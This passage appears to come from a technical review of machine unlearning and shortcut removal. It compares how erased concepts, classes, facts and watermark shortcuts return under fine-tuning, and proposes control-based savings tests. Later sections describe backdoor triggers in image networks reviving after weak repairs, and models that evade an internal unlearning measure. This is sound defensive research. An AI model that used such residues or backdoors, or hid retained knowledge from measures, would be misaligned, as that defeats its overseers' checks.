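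Suriyakumar and colleagues also explain this mathematically, using a linear model that receives a noisy image xₜ = √αₜ x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) ε and predicts the noise ε as Wxₜ. Let P be the projection onto the directions that represent the erased concept, and assume complete erasure, so PW = 0. They prove a lower bound on the gradient in these directions and conclude that any overlap between the erased concept and the new training is enough to bring back some of the concept.

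Their formulas allow a simpler calculation. If Σₜ is the average of xₜxₜᵀ, the gradient of the squared error is 2(WΣₜ − √(1 − αₜ) I). Multiplying by P removes the first term and leaves −2√(1 − αₜ) P, which doesn't depend on the new images because random noise has a component in every direction. The weights in the erased directions therefore start to grow, and they would grow just as fast in a model that had never learned the concept. The linear model explains why erased directions don't stay empty, but because it describes learning from scratch, it can't explain how a model generates a face that isn't in its new training data.

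### Classifiers that forgot a class

Class unlearning is closer to the smile classifier case because it uses ordinary image networks. It aims to make the network stop recognising one class, such as ships, while keeping its accuracy on the others.

Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, found that plain fine-tuning on a few pictures of the forgotten class did little to restore it. In the one case where it did more, the network also lost much of its accuracy on other classes. But pictures of the forgotten class still formed a cluster in the network's internal representation, so Ha and colleagues also tried averaging the representations of five pictures and blending the result into the last layer's weights for that class, leaving all earlier layers unchanged. On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on the forgotten class from 0% to 84% after unlearning with a method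 called DELETE, and from 0% to 95% after unlearning with SalUn.

These figures are less alarming when compared with the control, a network retrained without the class, which reached 59% from the same five pictures. Features that tell nine classes apart are evidently also good at separating a tenth. Six of the nine unlearning methods ended above the control on CIFAR-10, but only three did on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. In four of the six cases below the control on CIFAR-100, unlearning had already ruined the network's accuracy on the remaining classes, so low recovery in those cases isn't evidence of careful forgetting.

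Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, went further by retraining without any pictures. They fed random points straight into the network's last layer. If the layer assigned a point to a remaining class with high confidence, they kept that label. If its confidence was low, they gave the point the label of the forgotten class. They then retrained only the last layer on these points and tested it on real pictures. Any success must depend on how the earlier layers already arrange the pictures.

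They also repeated the five-picture test of Ha and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy on the forgotten class for CIFAR-10, with each of the ten classes forgotten in turn.

| Network | After unlearning | Five-picture test | Random-point test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 10.5% | 32.7% |
| Finetune | 0.0% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 1.4% | 33.2% |
| SalUn | 8.4% | 44.4% | 80.9% |
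| DELETE | 0.0% | 75.9% | 95.2% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 70.9% | 96.2% |

Four of the five unlearned networks in the table had an accuracy of about 1% or less after unlearning, but their recovery under the random-point test ranged from 32% to 96%. Finetune and SCRUB did no worse than retraining from scratch, while DELETE and Bad Teacher had removed almost none of the information about the class. A network trained without the class still reached 33% without being shown any images of it, so accuracy up to about a third is not evidence of memory.

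The size of the residue also depends on the data. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the retrained control reached 39% in the random-point test, and only two of the ten methods averaged more than that. Dehghani and colleagues emphasise the worst case, meaning the largest excess over the control for any class. This can exaggerate the problem, because the largest of several noisy differences will often be positive. For Finetune on CIFAR-10, the largest excess is 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though average recovery was slightly below the control's.

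For the control, the five-picture test restored 59% in the experiment by Ha and colleagues but 10.5% here, even though both used the same data and the same type of network. The choice of class is unlikely to explain the gap, since no class exceeded 18% here. Details of how the two groups ran the test probably matter, which is a good reason to measure the control in the same experiment instead of borrowing a figure from another.

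Plain fine-tuning can sometimes reverse unlearning. Dehghani and colleagues cite work by Siddiqui and colleagues in which fine-tuning on the retained data alone reversed image classifiers' forgetting of individual examples. This test is closer to routine maintenance than the other classifier tests because the fine-tuning data contained nothing from the forget set.

### Not knowing and not using

After unlearning or shortcut removal, the weights may still hold traces of what was removed, and the experiments above show that a good score after the edit isn't enough to tell whether they do. The comparison has limits, though.

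Unlearning removes stored content, such as a book title or a face, whereas a shortcut is a link between a feature and a label. A model would not produce "Le Petit Sultan" by chance, so its return is clear evidence of memory. A link such as "bold watermark means smiling" is much simpler, and a network that already detects both watermarks and smiles might learn it from a few images. A control model is therefore even more important for shortcuts than for stored content.

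The control also differs from the one used in unlearning, which is a network trained without the forget set. The owner of the smile classifier can't train a control this way, because every portrait carries a watermark, bold or faint. A fair control would be a network trained on portraits in which boldness and smiling are unrelated. It may still have learned to detect the watermark, just as a network that never saw ships has features that help to recognise them.

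Unlearning tests often assume an adversary who chooses both the data and the training method to bring the material back. The classifier's owner wants the correction to last and will probably use ordinary fine-tuning. The weak effect of plain fine-tuning in class unlearning is therefore more relevant to the owner than to a person whose face a network should have forgotten, since someone trying to recover the face can use a better method. However, nearly every image in the owner's new data contains the watermark, which still predicts the label, and few of the tests above put such direct pressure on the model to relearn what was removed.

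Finally, unlearning has to remove the material from the model, whereas shortcut removal only has to stop the model from using the artifact. A classifier with frozen early layers and a fixed projection may still detect the watermark reliably without using it in its predictions. That would count as failed unlearning, but it may be good enough for the classifier's owner as long as nobody removes the projection or trains the early layers.

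### An indirect test for shortcuts

Fine-tuning a corrected classifier on watermarked portraits is like retraining a language model on its forget set, because the new data teach the shortcut. Following the split used by Hu and colleagues, one could instead fine-tune the classifier on data that don't directly teach it to use the old watermark, either portraits without any watermark or portraits where a different artifact predicts the label. Adding the old watermark to test images would then show whether reliance on it has risen.

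A single pruned unit shows when this could happen. Suppose the unit still detects the watermark, but pruning has set its outgoing weight to zero once. Its activation is h = ka + ms, where a is the watermark and s is something else that excites the unit. For example, the unit may respond to white lettering in general, and the new portraits may carry a date stamp that predicts smiling. The old watermark is absent, so a = 0 throughout the new data. One training step changes the outgoing weight from zero to ηE[(y − ŷ)h], which is ηmE[(y − ŷ)s]. Adding the old watermark to a test image then changes the output by

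ηkm · E[(y − ŷ)s]

Reliance on the old watermark returns although no training image contained it. This happens only if the unit's response to the watermark (k), its response to the date stamp (m), and the correlation between the stamp and the remaining error are all non-zero. With η = 0.1, k = 1, m = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.36, the first step increases this reliance by 0.018. Under the same conditions, biased data with the old watermark increased it by 0.036.

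This step restores nothing unless something in the new data both activates the old detector and predicts the remaining error, even if the detector is intact. This may be why wording mattered so much in the experiments of Yoon and colleagues, where only some of the new questions used the part of the model that unlearning had blocked. The test should therefore use several sets of new images, some with artifacts that look like the old watermark and some with artifacts that don't. Each set should get the same number of training steps, with measurements along the way, because recovery can peak early.

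The control model needs the same fine-tuning as the corrected classifier. If the control has its own unit for white lettering, fine-tuning on date stamps will make it sensitive to watermarks too, so only the corrected classifier's reliance beyond the control's is evidence of residue. Fine-tuning can also make a network more confident in general, which enlarges its response to almost any change in the image. To allow for this, one could also add a mark the network has never seen, and check that the old watermark has a larger effect and pushes the output towards "smiling".

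The refusal experiment by Glass and colleagues is close to such a test for language models, because very few of its fine-tuning examples were refusals. But those few could have taught the behaviour directly.

If the result were positive, cropping the watermark out of the new portraits would not be enough to protect the smile classifier, because the date stamps left in the pictures could revive the old shortcut. The owner would see nothing wrong on the cropped portraits and would discover the problem only when watermarked ones came in again.

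## How can durable removal be told from suppression?

Biased data can teach almost any trainable classifier to rely on the watermark, so the shortcut's return alone doesn't prove that the correction left part of it in the model. The evidence comes from comparing how fast the corrected model returns to the shortcut with how fast a control model, such as the clean classifiers of Min and colleagues, learns it under the same fine-tuning.

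### Parity and resistance

Removal counts as durable if the corrected model learns the shortcut no faster than the control, a standard called parity. Resistance is a stricter standard that requires the corrected model to learn it more slowly than the control.

Parity suits claims about what a correction did to the weights. A developer who passes a corrected network on to others, or a researcher who compares pruning with projection, wants to know whether the earlier training on biased data still has an effect. The owner of the smile classifier may need resistance. If next year's portraits carry the same watermark, the control would learn to rely on it, and a corrected model that only matches the control will fail too. The correction has to slow relearning of the shortcut for at least as long as the planned fine-tuning lasts. If the owner can instead collect portraits in which the watermark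 and the smile are unrelated, low reliance at the start is enough.

A network can resist relearning a shortcut and still contain a residue of it, such as a watermark detector behind a fixed projection, so it should be tested with and without the projection. Slow learning can also indicate damage, since a heavily pruned network may learn everything slowly. One check is to bias a separate set of portraits with an artifact that neither model has seen, such as a coloured border. If the corrected model is also slow to learn the border, its resistance isn't specific to the watermark.

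Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of ways to keep models from retaining data, also argue for judging forgetting by how easily a model relearns. They took CIFAR-10 classifiers that had unlearned one class and trained them to recover it, while limiting how far the weights could move from their starting values. Classifiers that had unlearned by gradient ascent regained almost all their accuracy on the class. Those that had unlearned by fine-tuning on the other classes recovered about as much as a retrained control when the limit was 0.4, but less than the control when it was 0.8, so the comparison depended on the limit. Many of the training images contained noise meant to make them hard to learn from, but the pattern was similar for forgotten classes without it.

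### A protocol for the smile classifier

The comparison needs three models.

| Model | Training before the test | Role in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Biased portraits | Sets the level of reliance that counts as a full return |
| Corrected | Biased portraits, then the correction | May contain a residue |
| Control | Portraits in which watermark and smile are unrelated | Gives the speed of learning the shortcut for the first time |

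The test itself has four steps:

1. Check that the corrected model and the control are equally accurate on clean portraits, meaning portraits without an informative watermark.
2. Fine-tune all three models on the same biased portraits, in the same order, with the same learning rate and a newly started optimiser.
3. After 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, swap the bold and faint watermarks on a fixed set of test portraits and record how much the output changes.
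4. Repeat this with several numbers of portraits, several strengths of correlation, several learning rates and several random seeds.

With very few biased portraits, the corrected model and the control may both fail to learn the shortcut, and with very many, both will learn it. A residue of the shortcut is visible only between these extremes, so testing with only one number of biased portraits could easily miss it, as could measuring only once at the end of training.

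*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) compared how a language model relearned partly forgotten facts with how it learned similar facts it had never been taught. The model's advantage on the previously taught facts was largest after about two updates and had almost vanished after sixteen.

### Savings

To put a number on the comparison, let T be the number of steps a model needs to reach half the original model's reliance. Then

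savings = 1 − T(corrected) / T(control)

The term "savings" comes from research on human memory. In an 1885 book, Hermann Ebbinghaus reported how much less time he needed to relearn a partly forgotten list than to learn it the first time. Psychologists later used savings to detect memories that recall and recognition tests had missed.

In an invented example, the original smile classifier has a reliance of 0.80, so the threshold is 0.40. The corrected model reaches it after 50 steps and the control after 400. Savings are 1 − 50/400 = 87.5%, which would be strong evidence of a residue if the control is fair. Savings of zero would mean that both models took the same number of steps. If the corrected model needed 600 steps, savings would be −50%, and a negative value means resistance.

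If a model doesn't reach the threshold during the test, its T is known only to exceed the number of steps taken. Dropping such runs would make the models look faster than they are. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same threshold for forgotten facts (half the original model's average probability of the right answer) and record runs that don't reach it as unfinished.

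Savings can be misleading if the control is less accurate on clean portraits than the corrected model. In the linear network analysed earlier, the correlation between the watermark and the remaining error is 0.36. If a network with less training outputs only 0.4y instead of 0.6y, the correlation is 0.54, so this network learns the shortcut 1.5 times as fast at first.

Suppose that a correction has left a small residue, so the corrected model needs 280 steps to learn the shortcut and a well-matched control needs 400. The true savings are 30%. If a weaker control learns 1.5 times as fast throughout, it needs about 267 steps, and the savings appear to be −5%, so the residue would look like slight resistance. If the correction itself has lowered accuracy on clean portraits, the corrected model learns the shortcut sooner even without a residue, so it would appear to have one.

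Two smile classifiers with equal accuracy are only roughly matched, because they can make different mistakes or be right with different degrees of confidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* that accuracy is a misleading measure of unlearning, because a fully unlearned model should agree with a retrained one even where both are wrong. The correlation between the watermark and the remaining error on the biased portraits is therefore worth calculating for both classifiers before fine-tuning. This takes one pass through the data and no training.

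Unequal reliance at the start causes a similar problem. Suppose the correction reduced reliance only to 0.30, while the control starts at zero. If both gain 0.001 per step, the corrected model reaches 0.40 after 100 steps and the control after 400. The savings are 75%, even though both models learn at the same speed. The incomplete correction matters to the owner, but the 75% figure doesn't measure how easily the model relearns what was removed. It would be fairer to count steps from the point where each model reaches 0.30.

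Zhou faced this problem with the partly forgotten facts, which the model still answered better than the never-taught ones. Measuring only the improvement from each starting point doesn't fully solve it, because the speed of improvement may depend on the starting point. Zhou therefore also used two methods to estimate the advantage for facts with equal starting levels. The advantage remained positive in all three training runs of the main experiment, though Zhou warns that both estimates are less reliable where few facts actually had equal starting levels.

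A test for parity also needs a margin, because two models will almost never learn at exactly the same speed. Zhou had planned to treat two sets of answer probabilities as equivalent if they were less than 0.03 apart on a standard measure of distance. But even models whose training differed only in the random seed were at least 0.040 apart on average, so no comparison could have passed. For the smile classifier, one should first train several controls and measure how much they differ. If they reach the threshold after 310 to 500 steps, a single corrected model that takes 360 steps is not evidence of either parity or a residue.

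### What should the control already know?

During the test, a control that has never seen a watermark has to learn both to detect it and to link it to smiling. The corrected model may learn either one faster because of its earlier training. A test of whether the old link has survived should therefore use a control that can already detect the watermark.

Zhou's experiment distinguishes durable removal from suppression for facts. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". For comparison, it also saw the two words in separate sentences that never linked them, or learned a wrong element for Myrorak. After 100 steps of training on unrelated new facts, the model relearned the correct links faster than it learned links it had never been taught. Averaged over the early measurements, the odds of the right answer had grown about 1.2 times as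 much for the links it was relearning. Having learned a wrong element gave no detectable advantage, so practice at answering that kind of question doesn't seem to explain the faster relearning.

The saving was only about 0.7 of an update, or roughly 18% of the cost of teaching the model an entirely new fact. (This percentage isn't directly comparable to the formula above, which divides by the control's time.) The model had also forgotten the facts through other training, whereas projection and pruning remove a shortcut deliberately. Still, the design carries over well to the smile classifier:

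- A network trained on bold and faint watermarks unrelated to smiling knows both parts of the shortcut but not the link.
- A network trained on portraits where the bold watermark goes with *not* smiling has learned to use the watermark, but in the wrong direction.
- A network trained on portraits without watermarks may know neither the watermark nor the link.

If the corrected model learns the shortcut faster than the last network but no faster than the first, its advantage probably comes from detecting the watermark and not from a surviving link. The first network isn't a perfect control either, because training on unrelated watermarks may have taught it to ignore them. It would then learn the shortcut unusually slowly, making the corrected model's advantage look too large. Comparing the corrected model with both networks gives a range for that advantage.

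A pretrained backbone, the general-purpose network from which a classifier starts, may already represent watermarks before it is trained on any portraits. The control should therefore start from the same backbone as the corrected model. Otherwise, knowledge from pretraining will look like a residue of the shortcut.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, ran into this with a vision transformer, pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, that had to forget one class. They compared twelve ways of forgetting it, including retraining from the pretrained network on the other classes only. To test whether the class was really gone, they found internal features that respond to it and changed their values at one layer:

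ĥ = h(unlearned) + α[h(original) − h(unlearned)]

Here h is the value of a feature, and α, set to 10, controls how strongly the edit pushes that value towards and beyond its original level. If accuracy on the forgotten class rose after the edit, the method was judged to have only suppressed the class.

By this test, even the retrained network had suppressed the class, although its fine-tuning data never contained it. On CIFAR-10, the edit raised the retrained network's accuracy on birds from 0% to between 96% and 100%, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues attribute this to general features inherited from pretraining. Without a control from the same backbone, researchers would have attributed the recovery to a failure of unlearning.

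Their test has another limitation. If an unlearned network computes the features exactly as the original did, the bracket in the formula is zero and the edit changes nothing. A method that alters only later layers could therefore score 0% even though every feature has survived. One method that resets layers did score 0% at each layer tested. Jang and colleagues interpret this as effective deletion, but the score alone doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the features at those layers were unchanged.

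A suitable control is often too expensive for large language models, but not for a ResNet-18 trained on 1,000 portraits.

### Reversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies forgetting in language models by whether it is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. Forgetting is reversible if brief relearning nearly restores the original performance on the forget set, and irreversible if a large drop remains. It is catastrophic if the model's other knowledge collapses too. The ideal is irreversible forgetting that isn't catastrophic.

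Xu and colleagues' definition of reversibility compares the relearned model with the original, not with a control, so it can't distinguish recovery from new learning. In one of their experiments, accuracy on the forget set was 78.9% in the original model and 83.8% after unlearning and relearning, so the model had learned something new as well as recovering what it had lost. They suggest that unlearning had helped the model form better representations, though extra training on the same text might also explain the gain. For shortcuts, their definition would be too easy to meet, because the control would also reach the original level of reliance given enough biased portraits, and every removal would then count as reversible.

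They also look for signs of reversibility inside the model by measuring how it differs from the original. The cosine between the main directions in which activations vary shows whether those directions have turned. Centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1, compares the two models' patterns of similarity between inputs. Fisher information measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight. Mean PCA distance measures how far each layer's average activation has moved in the plane of the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most, then averages this distance over the layers.

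The table gives their results for Yi-6B, a language model that went through 100 rounds of unlearning by gradient ascent and then relearned the forget set.

| Learning rate for unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 0.00003 | about 0% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

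The model that couldn't recover had a clearly larger distance than the two that could, but it was also broken. Its accuracy on material it should have kept was 1.8% even after relearning, compared with 65.5% originally. An engineer could use the distance to detect that a correction has wrecked a network, but this experiment doesn't show that it can distinguish precise removal from suppression.

Similar distances can also go with very different outcomes. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used a method that updates only influential weights. The mean PCA distance was 11.8, almost the same as in the second row of the table, yet accuracy on the forget set rose only from 37.8% to 46.9% after relearning, a result they call "seemingly irreversible". Both the method and the relearning data differed from those in their main experiments. Here the relearning data came from the material the model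 was meant to keep, whereas in the main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Biased portraits are closer to the forget set than to the retained material, so if a shortcut failed to return after fine-tuning on other data, that would be weak evidence of durable removal.

Xu and colleagues limit their claim to predictions under a fixed relearning procedure and conclude that no single measure can reliably certify that unlearning is durable.

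### Predicting a return without retraining

Song and colleagues tested the predictive value of an internal measure on a larger scale, using 398 published versions of a language model, each made to unlearn facts about TOFU's invented authors by one of eight methods. Their measure, J-Access, uses questions about a forgotten author that don't contain the author's name. It estimates which words the model's intermediate activations would make most likely if later layers processed them in the usual way, and checks whether part of the name is among the top ten. A score of 0 matches a model trained without the forgotten authors, and a score of 1 matches the model before unlearning.

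The median score was 0.69, and 73% of the unlearned models had significantly more access to the names than the control. Song and colleagues then retrained a selection of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the control the same training and subtracted its gains to account for how easy the facts were to learn.

Models with higher scores tended to recover more, but the correlation was a modest 0.33 after adjusting for how well each model had appeared to forget and how capable it remained. The measure also did not predict which individual facts would return. It could help researchers choose which of many corrected models to test first, but a low score wouldn't justify skipping the test.

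The measure became misleading when Song and colleagues trained models to minimise it. Scores fell, but the models recovered more after retraining, apparently because they had learned to hide the names from the measure. An engineer who adjusts a projection until a watermark detector fails runs a similar risk, as Fel and colleagues' experiment with LEACE showed. Any detector used to judge a correction should therefore not be used to make it.

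### Proposals to certify removal

A model's outputs alone are a poor basis for certifying removal. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, show this with image classifiers that only appear to forget. One method changes only the last layer of the network, and another returns substitute answers for the images in question. These methods passed output-based checks about 97% of the time.

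One proposed method compares the internal representations of the original and unlearned networks. It checks which units are active, how far the activations move, whether each image keeps the same neighbours, and how close it stays to other images of its class. To count as removal, the changes must be larger for the forgotten images than for similar images the network was meant to remember, and at least two of the four measures must exceed what random regrouping of the images would produce. The method was right in 98.9% of cases for forgotten classes and 94.9% for individual images.

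This is good evidence that something inside the network changed for the forgotten images, but not that the change will last. A correction could move the watermark's direction far enough to pass the check and still leave a detector that further training can reconnect.

The *RULER* metrics proposed by Cosma and Finke (2026) come closer to parity because one of them uses a retrained control. For each forgotten record, it calculates the cosine similarity between the unlearned model's representation and that of a control trained from the same random seed. It then averages these similarities and subtracts the median similarity for the remembered records:

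M₂ = mean similarity (forgotten) − median similarity (remembered)

A value of zero means the two models agree as well on forgotten records as on the rest, and a negative value suggests a residue. Four unlearning methods that had passed the usual output tests left a statistically significant residue in 10 of 12 cases, with each method applied to forget sets of three sizes.

However, the residues were small, and the result depends on the calculation. When Cosma and Finke subtracted the mean for the remembered records instead of the median, the number of significant cases in a simpler test fell from 12 to 3. Most of their data were tables of records about people such as bank customers and patients. The metric measures how a model represents those records, not how fast it would relearn them.

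A similar certificate for the smile classifier could compare how strongly the corrected model and the control respond to the watermark at each layer. A weaker response should generally mean slower relearning, since the first step in the earlier examples grows with the square of the detector's strength. But the response doesn't measure how easily training can connect the detector to the output, so the certificate would still need to be checked against relearning tests.

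Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee based on weights instead. They add random noise to a model's weights many times and record how well each noisy copy performs on the forgotten material. The results put a limit on the performance of noisy copies of any other model whose weights lie within a distance η. If the limit is to hold with probability q, and the noise has standard deviation σ, one reads it off at the percentile

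Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For q = 0.9 and η = σ, this is the 98.9th percentile. Applied to a shortcut, it would mean that if 98.9% of the noisy copies of a corrected classifier have a reliance below 0.1, then at least 90% of the noisy copies of any classifier within distance η do too.

The guarantee covers every kind of training that stays within that distance, including training on biased data. No finite set of relearning tests can cover all of these. But the guarantee is harder to use over longer distances. For η = 3σ, the formula uses roughly the 99.999th percentile, and estimating that takes more than 100,000 noisy copies. More noise would reduce this number but may ruin the classifier. The guarantee applies to noisy copies of the fine-tuned classifier, not to the classifier itself, so the owner would have to add the same noise before using it. The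 owner would also have to check that fine-tuning had not moved the weights further than η.

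## What makes a removal last through further training?

Further training on biased data pushes a classifier towards relying on the watermark, no matter how it was corrected. One kind of protection reduces this push during training, so whoever runs the training must cooperate. Another changes the weights beforehand so that the push has less effect. An owner who does every update in-house can use either kind, but a company that hands its corrected network to customers can rely only on the second.

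### Carrying the projection into the next run

The simplest protection is to leave the P-ClArC step in the network and freeze the layers before it, which completely prevented shortcut reliance from returning in the linear network. This takes almost no extra computation, but the next trainer has to know about the step and can't adapt the early layers to a new camera, for example. If the early layers have to change, someone must keep re-estimating the direction during training, as Fel and colleagues did every 50 steps. Each estimate requires images with and without the artifact, so the owner needs to keep a labelled set.

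Removing even a well-estimated artifact direction leaves part of the signal behind. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) added artifacts to images and compared the average change in a network's activations with the estimated direction. In VGG-16, an older image network, the cosine between the two was above 0.9 when they estimated the direction from the correlation between activations and artifact labels, and below 0.6 when they used a support vector machine or a similar classifier.

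Projecting out a direction whose cosine with the average signal is c leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of that signal, which is 44% for c = 0.9 and 80% for c = 0.6. By the earlier calculation, the first training step would then restore about 19% as much reliance as it would without the projection for c = 0.9, and about 64% as much for c = 0.6.

Projection can also damage a network. In the same experiments, P-ClArC reduced one network's accuracy on artifact-free skin images from 84.2% to 19.7%, although it barely changed accuracy on ImageNet. Dreyer and colleagues fine-tuned the networks before adding the projection and not afterwards, so the later layers could not adapt to it.

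Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025, applies a projection only during training. It is meant to stop the model from learning to use an unwanted concept in its fine-tuning data, so that the model can later run without the projection. The linear network shows when this could work for a watermark. With the projection in place, the gradient on the last layer's weights u has no component along v, so training doesn't change the component of u along v. If u still comes from the original biased classifier, the old reliance returns when the projection is removed. The owner should therefore first absorb the projection into the weights by replacing u with (I − vvᵀ)u. If the early layers are frozen and the direction is exact, the classifier would then stay corrected after the projection is removed, but only until someone trains it without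 one.

### Penalising the artifact's direction

RR-ClArC, which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, relies on a penalty instead of a projection. In full, the extra loss term is

λ(∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)²

Here a is the activation vector at the chosen layer, f(a) is the list of class scores the later layers compute from it, and m weights each class. The product of the gradient with v measures how the weighted scores change as the artifact increases slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As with a projection, the layers up to and including the chosen one must stay frozen.

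The weights in m can restrict a correction to one class, which a projection can't do. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to ImageNet pictures of tench, a kind of fish, but a timestamp also resembles legitimate evidence for the class "digital clock". Penalising only the score for "tench" preserved accuracy on clocks and related classes, while P-ClArC lowered it.

The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on images without and with the artifact, in that order.

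| Task and artifact | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, brighter image | 75.1% / 46.3% | 75.0% / 70.7% | 71.1% / 74.2% |
| Skin lesions, data hidden in pixel values | 81.8% / 56.8% | 60.8% / 59.9% | 78.5% / 71.2% |
| ImageNet, timestamp | 66.7% / 52.9% | 67.0% / 61.7% | 66.5% / 64.0% |
| Blond hair, collar | 96.8% / 58.3% | 96.5% / 64.4% | 95.8% / 75.3% |

RR-ClArC gave the highest accuracy on images with the artifact in all four tasks. It lowered accuracy on artifact-free images by at most 5.5 percentage points across the three architectures tested. Training VGG-16 with RR-ClArC took about 20% longer.

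All these networks trained on biased images for ten epochs with the penalty active, so the results show that the penalty can keep reliance low during biased training. They don't show what happens after the penalty is removed. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a later round of fine-tuning could unfreeze all the layers, but only if it uses clean data.

A small calculation shows why the penalty has to be part of every biased run. Take the earlier example in which the valid feature matches the label in 90% of cases and the watermark in 95%, and let w be the weight on the watermark. With the penalty λw² added, training settles at

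w = 0.324 / (0.482 + 2λ)

Without a penalty, w settles at 0.67, as before. With the penalty, it settles at 0.13 for λ = 1 and 0.016 for λ = 10. If the next trainer omits the penalty, w returns to 0.67. Starting from 0.13 with a learning rate of 0.1, w passes half of 0.67 after 13 steps of ordinary training.

### Trimming each update after training

Sometimes the owner can't influence the training but can still edit its result. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, do this by comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning. For each weight matrix they calculate the change, ΔW, and split it into simple parts by singular value decomposition:

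ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each part multiplies the input's component along vᵢ by σᵢ and adds the result to the output along uᵢ. Sun and Troitskii order the parts by σᵢ, keep the largest few and add them back to the old weights. If a matrix has 512 parts, keeping 5% leaves 26. The procedure needs a copy of the old weights but no further training.

They tested truncation on three language models and four text tasks. In CivilComments, which asks whether a comment is toxic, the shortcut is the mention of certain social groups, which is common in toxic comments. In the other three tasks (MNLI, FEVER and QQP), the shortcut is a large overlap in words between two texts. The table shows how much truncation reduced the accuracy gap between examples that follow the shortcut and examples that contradict it.

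| Model | CivilComments | MNLI | FEVER | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68% | 41% | 42% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 42% | 23% | 34% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% | 44% | 38% |

Each figure is the largest reduction achieved with an accuracy loss of less than two percentage points. The abstract reports up to a fivefold reduction on CivilComments, but 68% is only about threefold. Keeping random parts worked less well on CivilComments, and keeping the smallest parts lowered accuracy faster than it narrowed the gap, so it matters which parts are kept.

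Sun and Troitskii say the method needs no group labels. That is true of the truncation itself, but they chose what share of parts to keep by measuring the gap on group-balanced validation data. The best share ranged from 5% to 20%, so an owner who can't measure the gap wouldn't know how much to keep.

Sun and Troitskii also tested a case in which they expected truncation to have nothing to separate. They added a marker to every negative film review and to no positive one, then fine-tuned a model on the reviews. The original model already classified about 87% of the test reviews correctly, so fine-tuning could teach it little besides the marker. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was only about 51%. As they kept fewer parts of the update, accuracy rose and the gap shrank until the model was almost back to its original state, so discarding the whole update would have worked just as well.

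An update of the smile classifier might fall into the same category if the classifier already recognises smiles and mostly learns the watermark from the new portraits. If the portraits also contain something worth learning, the method helps only when the watermark ends up among the small parts. Sun and Troitskii suspect that broad, dominant patterns go into the large parts and weaker regularities into the small ones. A watermark that matches 98% of the labels is a dominant pattern, so truncation could keep it.

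Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. On CivilComments, LoRA updates had nearly the same gap as ordinary fine-tuning, whatever their rank, so limiting an update's rank during training doesn't have the same effect as truncating it afterward. All the measurements come from immediately after truncation. The removal needn't last through another biased run if the owner repeats the truncation every time, but each run would start with whatever reliance the last truncation left.

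### How far is the repaired network from the old one?

If the next trainer won't cooperate, the weights themselves have to resist. Min and colleagues looked for a reason why their exactly repaired networks resisted a planted trigger when the pruned ones didn't. They used linear mode connectivity, which asks whether two networks are joined by a straight line of equally good networks. If W₀ and W₁ are the two sets of weights, the points on the line are

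W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁, with t between 0 and 1

At t = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its values in the two networks. The networks are linearly connected if the error stays low at every point on the straight line between them.

Min and colleagues mixed the weights of a compromised network and a repaired one in varying proportions, and measured how often the trigger worked on each mixture. None of the repaired networks they tested was linearly connected to the compromised one. But for the repairs that failed under retuning, the trigger began working again at a much smaller share of the compromised network's weights than it did for exact repair. Near an equal mix, attack success had passed 20% for the repairs that failed, but was at most 2% for exact repair. After exact repair, the trigger returned only when more than 80% of each weight came from the compromised network.

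This fits the idea that a weak repair stops as soon as the trigger no longer works, leaving the network close to weights where the trigger still works. But fine-tuning doesn't have to follow a straight line, so where the change occurs along the line is only a clue to how fast the trigger returns.

Min and colleagues turned the clue into a method called path-aware minimisation. A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so they start by reconstructing an approximate one and put it on clean images with their correct labels. At each training step they calculate the gradient at a point a short distance back towards the compromised network,

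W + ρ(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

and use it to update W. Here W is the current repaired network and ρ is the distance. The trigger works better at that point than at W, so there is still an error to correct. The updates therefore continue after the trigger has stopped working at W itself.

The next table gives attack success before and after the five-epoch retuning with at most ten triggered images, averaged over trigger types. In every row, 5% of the original training images carried the trigger. The last column compares the compromised network's accuracy on ordinary images before and after path-aware minimisation.

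| Data and network | Path-aware minimisation, before → after retuning | Exact repair, after retuning | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.2% → 4.6% | 2.2% | 94.6% → 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 1.4% → 4.5% | 2.2% | 89.6% → 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.2% → 1.0% | 0.5% | 78.8% → 75.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.6% → 7.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% → 68.2% |

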